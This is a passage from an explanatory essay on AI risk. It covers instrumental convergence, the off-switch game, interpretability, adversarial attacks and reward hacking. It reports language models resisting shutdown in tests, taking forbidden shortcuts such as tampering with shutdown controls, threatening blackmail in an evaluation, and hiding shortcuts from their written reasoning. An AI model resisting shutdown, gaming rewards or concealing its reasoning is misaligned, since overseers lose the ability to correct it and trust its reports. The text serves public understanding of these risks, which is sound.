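Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, restated the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), dividing it into two theses. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider readership.

The orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts hardly any limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A machine could be brilliant at all of these and use them only to calculate digits of pi. The thesis could be true even if there are moral truths, because a machine might plan superbly without grasping them, or might grasp them and not act on them.

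The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list is close to Omohundro's: preserving itself, keeping the same goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and getting more resources. Modest goals don't necessarily prevent this. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them, then use extra resources to check that there were 32, then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside and the machine has nothing else to do, it has no reason to stop.

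The whole argument can now be set out:

1. A machine chooses the actions that best serve its final goal.
2. For most final goals, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. So it has a reason to resist people who try to switch it off, change its goal or take its resources.
4. Intelligence by itself does not give it a goal that would outweigh this reason.

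Bostrom qualified each thesis. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, not about which machines people are likely to build. He also listed cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for example to make a promise that others could trust, and said that resources are not worth acquiring when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

Later researchers tried to make the second premise exact by counting goals. Suppose a machine can bring about any one of ten futures, and in one of them it is off. If nobody knows anything about its goal, each future is equally likely to serve that goal best, so the chance that the machine favours shutdown is one in ten. With a thousand futures, the chance is one in a thousand. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published a more sophisticated result of this kind in 2023, for machines that face situations outside their training.

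The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that their result assumes we can learn nothing from a machine's training about how it will score new situations. People who have learned not to steal pets won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Trained models also carry over much of what they have learned, though not perfectly. This seems right to me as a criticism of the counting, but it does not show that what carries over will be what the makers intended.

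### The shutdown calculation

Simple arithmetic can explain why a machine might resist shutdown. Suppose the machine scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if somebody switches it off first, and the chance of being switched off is 10%.

leave the switch alone = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

Now suppose the machine can make shutdown impossible, at a cost of 0.01 in time and effort.

block the switch = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

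A machine that chooses the action with the higher expected score will block its off switch if the risk of being shut down before it finishes its task would lower that score more than blocking the switch would. Survival isn't part of the score, so the machine would let people switch it off once the task was done.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The machine is a maximiser. One that settled for any expected score above 0.85 would have no reason to touch the switch.
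- Its goal is fixed. When somebody asks it to stop, finishing the task is still worth 1 and shutdown is still worth 0.
- It is aware of the switch. Samuel's checkers program compared only legal moves, and blocking a switch is not a move in checkers.
- It can act on what it knows. A program that only prints answers may have no means of blocking anything.

Engineers used to get the last two of these without any effort, because their programs dealt only with a chessboard or a payroll. Agents built from language models can read about the computer they run on and give it commands. It is much less clear whether they are maximisers with fixed goals, since nobody types in their goals, and training can instil a goal that nobody intended.

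### Can designers just leave out the survival drive?

A common objection is that the argument projects animal instincts onto machines. Animals avoid death because those that didn't left fewer descendants. Machines have no such ancestry, so a machine would care about staying on only if its designers made it care. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Samuel had made nearly the same point to Wiener in 1960.

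Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the best-known reply, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In a 2016 article for Scientific American, he wrote that a machine's tendency to preserve itself follows from having a purpose, and is neither innate nor something people put in. A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch.

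I find Bostrom's example of tax returns more convincing than the coffee. Few people have an urge to fill in a tax return, and evolution did not give them one, but most do it because not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Bostrom used the example to explain why he disliked Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. The example also answers the objection about evolution. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, notes that the same logic applies to committees and companies, which nobody thinks have survival instincts.

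So designers cannot prevent the problem just by leaving out a fear of death. A stronger version of the objection is that they can add other goals. Russell's robot resists because fetching coffee is its *sole* directive. Thorstad points out that a machine may have many goals, including respecting people's preferences, and that we cannot tell whether it would resist shutdown without knowing all its goals and how much each one counts.

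Suppose the machine in the shutdown calculation also loses 0.5 whenever it goes against people's wishes. Blocking the switch now scores 0.49, compared with 0.90 for leaving it alone. If the penalty is only 0.05, blocking scores 0.94 and the machine still resists. Designers would therefore need to give the machine the right goal and give that goal enough weight. Thorstad thinks that those who fear catastrophe have not shown this to be especially difficult. In his view, a machine would have to care extremely little about people to cause a disaster after an urgent warning. His dog, he notes, sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him. He argues more broadly in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the leading defences of instrumental convergence establish only a weak form of it.

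The comparison to dogs is reassuring partly because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and know how they behave. Nobody has comparable experience with machines cleverer than people. I think Thorstad has shown that the argument is incomplete, but not that its conclusion is false.

Machines might also pick up evolved drives indirectly. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another. One explanation, so far only a suggestion, is that they learned the pattern from human data, since people write a great deal about protecting themselves and those they love. If so, evolution contributed to the drive, and the designers did not choose it.

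### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed giving a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone by making it unsure of its goal. The machine tries to do what is best for a particular person, but it does not know exactly what that is, and it treats the person's decisions as evidence about it.

In their game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which lets a person switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

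act at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off = 0

propose and wait = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The person allows the action if it is good. If it is bad, she vetoes it and the result is 0. Waiting therefore lets the robot avoid the bad cases without giving up the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

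This works only if the switch gives the robot information. If somebody pressed it at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act.

People are not lightning, but they do make mistakes. Suppose the person decides correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad.

propose and wait = 0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4

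This is more than 2 only if *q* is above 0.6. If the person is right half the time, waiting is worth 1, so the robot should ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the correct result. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

An overconfident robot is more worrying. If it puts the chance that its action is good at 99%, it estimates that acting at once is worth 9.8 and that waiting for a person who is right 95% of the time is worth only 9.4. It therefore overrides her, and if its confidence is mistaken, this is when people most need the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too certain of what people want and considers them irrational. Making the robot as unsure as possible would not solve the problem, because it would then be unable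 to choose anything useful to propose.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error. The original relied on convenient assumptions about both. Two problems remain. First, the robot in the game can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know by itself, and then decide. Second, the game assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. It shows why such a machine would accept correction but not how to build one. A machine that was unsure how many paperclips to make would have no reason to consult anybody.

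Other researchers would rather train the machine to have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button made the game longer. They rewarded the agents both for playing well in whatever time they had and for showing no preference between short and long games. The method worked nearly perfectly on the grids. But the agents pass up coins they could have collected in a longer game, and Thorstad thinks this kind of loss could become very large for a machine doing useful work.

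### Tests on language models

For decades, people could argue only in theory about whether a machine would resist being shut down. That changed in 2025, when several leading language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism during tests so they could finish a simple task (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026).

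Researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes one of the models tested, thought the instructions had caused the behaviour. The models had been told to solve a set of maths problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they reran a version of the test with a clear statement that shutdown took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 trials, and two OpenAI models complied in all of theirs. The models still complied when told that a newer model would replace them. Gemini's written reasoning had also shown signs that it suspected a trick.

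This is good evidence against a strong survival instinct, though the researchers do not rule out a mild one. Schlatter and colleagues had found that some models kept interfering even when explicitly told not to, but the DeepMind team found that those instructions worked less well than its own. According to Thorstad, most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models Schlatter and colleagues tested.

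It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which never required a survival instinct. The DeepMind team also found that the models always complied if the shutdown came after they had finished the task. The shutdown calculation predicts this, because a machine that has already scored its 1 gains nothing by staying on. One commenter on the post argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, which is the reasoning people had warned about. Another replied that this was a narrow kind of convergence, tied to the task at hand, and didn't show a general habit of self-preservation. I think the distinction matters a lot in practice, because a clear instruction can apparently prevent the narrow kind, at least for now, whereas a model with the general habit might resist whatever its instructions were.

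In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid these problems by using more realistic office work. They gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a useful shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as tampering with shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, which works out at about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight.

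The models took shortcuts 15.7 percentage points more often when the approved procedure could not succeed, but telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is roughly what one would expect of systems that break rules to finish a task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that the behaviour need not involve a strategic plan against people, and some of the shortcuts in their study have little to do with self-preservation.

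Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. The studies covered only models available up to mid-2025, and none came close to reproducing real use. The reviewers doubt that responsible researchers can ever run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours, since it would give a machine a real chance to escape control.

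## From 2012: trained models whose workings their makers cannot read

Omohundro could state that his robot's goal was to play good chess, but nobody can confidently state a language model's goal, because its makers never programmed one in and cannot find one by reading its parameters. Opacity, the difficulty of telling from a system's parameters why it does what it does, mattered little in practice until 2012, when opaque systems began to outperform the alternatives.

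In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program called AlexNet in ImageNet, a contest to name the main object in each of many photographs. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and, in AlexNet's case, passes on the total if it is above zero. AlexNet had about 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. Neural networks were decades old, but most had been small, and few people depended on one. Within a few years companies were using large ones to recognise faces, transcribe speech and translate.

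### Parameters without names

In the learned spam filter, every parameter belonged to a word, so anyone could see what the 0.3 for "regards" was for, even if the number was strange. In a neural network, only the first layer works on things with names, such as the brightness of a pixel. A parameter of 0.3 in the fifth layer means that the output of one unnamed unit counts slightly in favour of another. There are also far too many parameters to read one by one. Reading AlexNet's aloud at one a second would take almost two years, and reading a trillion would take more than 31,000.

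Researchers can record the output of every unit while a model responds to a prompt, which Quanta Magazine compares to having an electrode on each neuron in a brain. They can also copy this activity from one prompt into another to see what changes, which has helped them find where a model stores certain facts. But even when they have strong evidence that a concept is in one part of a model, they can sometimes change the model's answers about it by editing a different part. In some experiments, when they turned off one part, other parts took over its function. Opacity can therefore also make a model harder to correct, since removing the component that seems to cause a bad behaviour may not remove the behaviour.

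### Burrell's three sources of opacity

In her 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three reasons people call a system a "black box". A company or government may hide how the system works. Most people also lack the technical skill to read code. Finally, learned systems calculate with huge numbers of parameters in ways that don't match how people reason.

Suppose a bank's computer refuses a woman a loan. She can't see the program because the bank keeps it secret. If a court made the bank publish it, she would probably need an expert to explain it. If the program is a large neural network, neither the expert nor the engineers who trained it may be able to explain the refusal.

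Secrecy, which disclosure would fix, and lack of skill, which education would fix, may both contribute to the public's fear. They can't explain a developer's fear, because the developer has the parameters, the training data and the skill. The only remaining explanation is the scale and form of the system. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

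Makers sometimes use opaque models when they don't have to. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for many decisions based on records, such as whether to grant bail, a model small enough to read can be as accurate as an opaque one. If she is right, a bank has little excuse for using an opaque model to decide on loans. But nobody has built a readable system that can hold a conversation or translate a novel nearly as well as a large language model, so developers of the systems people fear most can't simply switch to readable ones.

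### Why one unit takes part in many concepts

Some early results were encouraging. Researchers who looked inside AlexNet found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others found single units in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. If every unit had such a function, people could label them all and read the network like a circuit diagram.

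In large language models, most units seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network may have more concepts to represent than it has units. It can fit them in by storing each concept as a pattern across several units and letting the patterns overlap, which they call superposition.

A network with two units and three concepts, such as snow, tax and jazz, is enough to show how this works. On a graph with unit 1's output on the horizontal axis and unit 2's on the vertical axis, each concept is an arrow of length 1. The three arrows are farthest apart when they are at 120 degrees to each other.

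snow = (1, 0)

tax = (−0.5, 0.87)

jazz = (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a concept, the network multiplies each of the two outputs by the matching number in that concept's arrow and adds the results. A text only about snow produces the outputs (1, 0).

snow detector = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

tax detector = 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5

jazz detector = 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.87) = −0.5

Each concept therefore produces a reading of −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, on the detectors for the other two. This does no harm as long as the network treats negative readings as zero. But when a text is about both snow and tax, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the snow and tax detectors each read about 0.5 instead of 1. A text about all three concepts, such as one on the tax on a jazz festival in the snow, would leave both units at zero, just as a text about none of them would.

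Suppose a researcher can see only unit 1. When its value is −0.5, the text might be about either tax or jazz. If she labels the unit "snow" because snow produces its strongest response, she misses its responses to tax and jazz. A real model has thousands of units in each layer, and the number of nearly separate directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so the possible overlaps are far harder to untangle.

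The arrangement works well only for concepts that rarely occur together. If three concepts each appear independently in one text in a hundred, two or more will appear together in only about one text in 3,400, but if each appears in half of all texts, that rises to one text in two. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained small networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important concepts when all five were common, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

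*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that rare concepts are natural candidates to be stored in overlapping directions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Some concepts, such as a fatal drug interaction, are both rare and safety-critical, but training to predict text gives a network little reason to store them more cleanly than other rare concepts.

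Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still listed superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses.

### Adversarial examples

The first widely discussed sign that neural networks don't recognize images the way people do came soon after AlexNet. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and his colleagues showed that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published the best-known example a year later. A network classified a picture as a panda with 58% confidence. After they added a faint pattern that looked like random noise, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

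Goodfellow's explanation was that very small changes add up. A colour photograph of the size AlexNet used contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a detector multiplies each number by a parameter of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes each number by 0.004, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

changes chosen to match the parameters' signs = 150,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 6

If the attacker changed the numbers at random, the effects would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.015. This is why a network can handle a grainy photograph and still fail on one that looks perfect. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition also contributes, perhaps because overlapping concepts give an attacker more to exploit.

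A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests that these errors are not malfunctions. The researchers altered photographs of dogs, for example, until a network classified them as cats, although people still saw dogs. They then labelled the photographs "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures mislabelled in this way. The new network recognised ordinary, unaltered cats fairly well, so the faint patterns in the altered photographs must have carried real information about cats that people don't notice. A network can therefore agree with people about almost every normal photograph while relying on different features.

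Researchers have reduced the problem but not solved it. On a standard set of small images, a model with the best defence reported in 2024 classified about 94% of unaltered images correctly, but only about 74% under attack. The equivalent attack on a language model is a prompt written to make it ignore its training or instructions. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against such prompts, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Many of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost every attack.

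### Tracing how a model adds two numbers

Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain learned systems by examining their insides. If superposition mixes concepts together, researchers can try to separate them again. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this by training a stand-in for the ordinary units of a language model. The stand-in has far more components, which they call features, and only a few are active at a time, so each is more likely to represent one thing. They then traced which features affected which others on the way to an answer.

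The stand-in is an approximation. The best stand-in for a small test model gave the same next word as that model in about half of a varied set of texts. It also doesn't replace attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another, so the researchers can see that information moved but not why.

In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Among other things, they traced how it adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. On one path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to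 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. But they had found that the model used a different method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

They also checked that the features helped produce the model's answers and didn't merely accompany them. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in unexpected places, including lists of academic references. The journal *Polymer* started in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model was using addition to predict the year. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Someone who had seen the feature active only in a bibliography would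 probably not have guessed that it did addition.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even then, they say, they find only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The examples are also short, such as a sum that can be stated in one step and has one right answer, whereas an agent might work for hours on a task that nobody has solved before.

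### Later tools

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives the public similar tools for every size of Gemma 3, a family of models that anyone can download, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tools have more than a trillion parameters in total, about eleven times as many as all the models they were built to explain, counting both the basic and the chat version of each size. The team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research" on this kind of tool. Earlier in 2025, it had found that a much simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests.

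Anthropic published two tools in 2026 that produce words instead of diagrams. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two extra copies of a model. One copy turns a record of the original's internal activity into a passage of text. The other tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone, and training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close. Leaving something important out of the text should make the reconstruction worse.

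Anthropic tested the tool on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. In this kind of exercise, a human or automated auditor tries to work out the motive behind the habits. Without seeing the training data, auditors who had the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those who had only other tools. Even with the tool, then, auditors missed the motive at least 85% of the time. The tool's descriptions can also be false. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text.

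The other tool looks for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to use a given word later. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the model's processing, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer, 8. When they swapped in the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model not made by Anthropic.

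These word patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, but removing them cut the model's success at reasoning in several steps to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently and recalled facts without them, so much of what it does depends on activity this tool doesn't detect. The tool also misses any concept that takes more than one token (a word or piece of a word that a model handles as a unit).

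All three of Anthropic's methods have shown that a model writing a rhyming couplet often selects the last word of the second line before it begins the line. Their agreement is better evidence than a result from any one method, though the same company developed all three. The results show that people know something about how language models work. But they fall well short of what a worried developer would want, which is a way to examine a new model and list everything it might try to do.

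### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers also have a source of information that takes less work to use. Since 2024, many language models have written out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, often at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls this a "unique opportunity" for safety, because people or other programs can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper adds that they will miss some misbehaviour.

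In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained why a model's written reasoning might be trustworthy. OpenAI rewards a model for the result of its reasoning and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive in training to make its reasoning look better than it is. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model from users partly because a company that publishes the text will want to tidy it up. In October 2026, Google gave an example of what can go wrong when training penalises the reasoning. It had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, and the model became more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

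The method also suits these models because a model that needs to write out its steps to solve a hard problem cannot easily leave those steps out of its text. The school method that Claude gave for 36 plus 59 was different because Claude gave it after solving the problem and hadn't needed it to get the answer.

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

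- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing anything down.

The last of these seems the hardest to fix, because it comes from making models more capable. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the text it does write may be accurate and still leave out what matters. Pachocki hopes to combine reading the text with tools that monitor a model's internal activity, and doesn't think the difficulties are insurmountable.

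### Does opacity justify fear?

Opacity alone frightens few people. Banks have used neural networks to read handwritten cheques since the 1990s, and few customers have worried about it. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971. People also trust teachers with their children and banks with their savings, though nobody can read another person's brain.

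They rely on a track record, and there is a simple way to estimate how reliable a system with a given record is. Suppose a system handles 3,000 cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have had only about a 5% chance of doing so, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. So we can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, but it might not be much lower. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 answers and gives 100 million answers a day will fail 50,000 times a day.

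The estimate holds only if the system stays the same, future cases resemble past ones, and somebody would have noticed a failure. A cheque reader meets these conditions because it does one job, the handwriting on cheques stays much the same, and customers complain when the amount is wrong. A language model that summarises the same kind of report every week nearly meets them. In such cases a good record can take the place of understanding how the system works, and fear of it would be hard to justify.

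A long record can be a poor guide when the cases change, as it was with aspirin. By the early 1980s, when aspirin had been in use for more than 80 years, researchers had linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Neither the drug's record in adults nor Vane's discovery a decade earlier had revealed this risk.

A closer example is KataGo, a neural network program for the board game Go that was stronger than any human player and had an excellent record against strong opponents. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. Amateurs could beat this program, but it beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, mainly by luring it into a circular formation that KataGo misjudged. Human players learned the trick and used it too. KataGo had this weakness all along, but its earlier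 opponents had never tried the trick.

Language models are also hard to test because they may respond differently when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude registered being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of the real conversations Anthropic examined. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never blackmailed him. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This makes the original result much less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model would blackmail a real executive, because suppressing those patterns may have disturbed it in other ways.

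Records of ordinary use avoid most of this problem, but they contain few of the situations people worry about, because most users never give a model a reason or the means to resist them.

The comparison with other people is also weaker than it looks. We expect a colleague who has been honest about small sums for ten years to be honest about a large one, because we know a lot about how people carry their habits into new situations. Adversarial examples show that a network can match human judgement on familiar cases and differ from it on unfamiliar ones. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and probably won't have one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. And even trusted colleagues often need a second signature for a large payment.

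Developers can give a model few permissions at first and add more as it builds a record of safe behavior. Drug trials work in a similar way, testing a drug on gradually larger groups of patients over years. But the drug stays the same throughout the trials, whereas AI companies often replace a model within months. The old model's record is weakest as evidence about how the new one will use abilities the old one lacked. For example, ten million harmless emails from a model that could not break into a computer are little evidence of how a model that can will behave.

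## From 2016: systems that meet the stated objective and miss the intended one

Opacity would matter less if training always gave a system the goal its makers intended. Training can fail to do this in two ways. In what researchers call reward hacking, developers can only measure something close to what they want, and the system learns to score well without doing what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the measure is right, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score in training.

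### The boat that went round in circles

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent by trial and error to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game doesn't directly award points for progress around the course, only for hitting targets along the way. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they trained the agent to raise its score.

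The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared, and never finished the race. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

To see why training would lead to this, suppose finishing the race takes 60 seconds and earns 100 points, while the loop earns 15 points every 5 seconds, or 180 points in the same time.

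finish the race = 100 points in 60 seconds

circle for 60 seconds = 12 × 15 = 180 points

The makers want the system to race well, and the score is what they can measure. For nearly every way a person would drive the boat, racing better also raises the score, because a boat that gets further round the course passes more targets. The two diverge only in a few unusual situations, but those can be the very situations where the score is highest.

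Better training can therefore make the result worse. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to drive the boat. For 999 of them, R equals U and is between 0 and 100. The other is the loop, where R is 180 and U is 0. A weak method tries ten ways at random and keeps the one with the highest R. It will miss the loop 99% of the time and typically end up with a U of about 91. A strong method that tries all 1,000 will always choose the loop and get a U of 0.

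Wiener had warned in 1960 about giving a machine the wrong purpose, and people who bred programs by simulated evolution had run into the problem in practice. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of blocks, hoping they would learn to walk. He kept the fastest ones and copied them with small changes. Some grew tall and fell over, which also covered ground quickly, so Sims had to let each creature topple before he started measuring. In a later experiment, a program that evolved repairs for faulty software had to fix a sorting routine. The test checked whether the routine's output was in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

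### Repairing the boat's score

Game designers have good reason to award points along the way. An agent that earned points only for finishing might never finish by chance, and would then have nothing to learn from. Google DeepMind (2020) calls these points shaping rewards and explains that they can change which strategy is best, as they did for the boat.

An obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing. Suppose the bonus is 100 points, and each race ends when the boat finishes or after three minutes, whichever comes first.

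finish at once = 100 + 100 = 200

circle for three minutes = 36 × 15 = 540

circle for two minutes, then finish = 24 × 15 + 200 = 560

The agent now finishes the race, as the designer asked, but it waits until the last minute to do so.

A better repair is a potential-based reward. In its simplest version, the designer gives every position on the course a value, higher nearer the finish, and rewards each move with the change in value. A boat that moves from a position valued at 30 to one valued at 40 gains 10 points and loses them if it goes back, so the rewards for a complete circle add up to zero. This solves the circling problem, but the designer would have to deal separately with boats that ram their rivals.

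OpenAI suggested avoiding hand-written scores, for instance by having people judge the agent's attempts. Developers now use human judgement to train nearly all language models, and it captures many things that nobody could write down as a formula. But the score then measures what people approve of, so a model can score well with a wrong answer if the person judging it doesn't notice the mistake.

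### The coin at the end of the level

Anyone who watched the boat practise would have seen that something was wrong. In goal misgeneralisation, the training can look perfect.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else, as the researchers intended. A computer generated the levels, so the agent couldn't do well by memorising a series of moves. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

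After training, the agent was good at reaching the coin. The researchers then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and got past obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent picked it up in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This may not show even partial success, because a character that runs to the right will often hit a coin by accident. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

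Training could not have taught the agent which goal the researchers meant, because reaching the coin and going to the right earned the same 10 points on every level. Langosco and colleagues think going right was easier to learn.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin. In a set of 100,000 levels, that is 2,000 levels. If running right misses a randomly placed coin a little under half the time, about 900 of those levels would reward looking for the coin over running right, and this seems to be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result, in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

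The remedy depends on knowing which two things training has failed to separate. The researchers knew because they had deliberately put the coin at the end. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was the same whether the agent followed colour or shape, and a designer who had never thought of yellow gems would not have known that the two needed separating.

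They also trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers provided two keys for every chest instead, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for most of them. It had learned to collect keys for their own sake. Omohundro expected machines to gather resources because they would calculate that more resources help, but this agent gathered keys it did not need, out of something more like habit.

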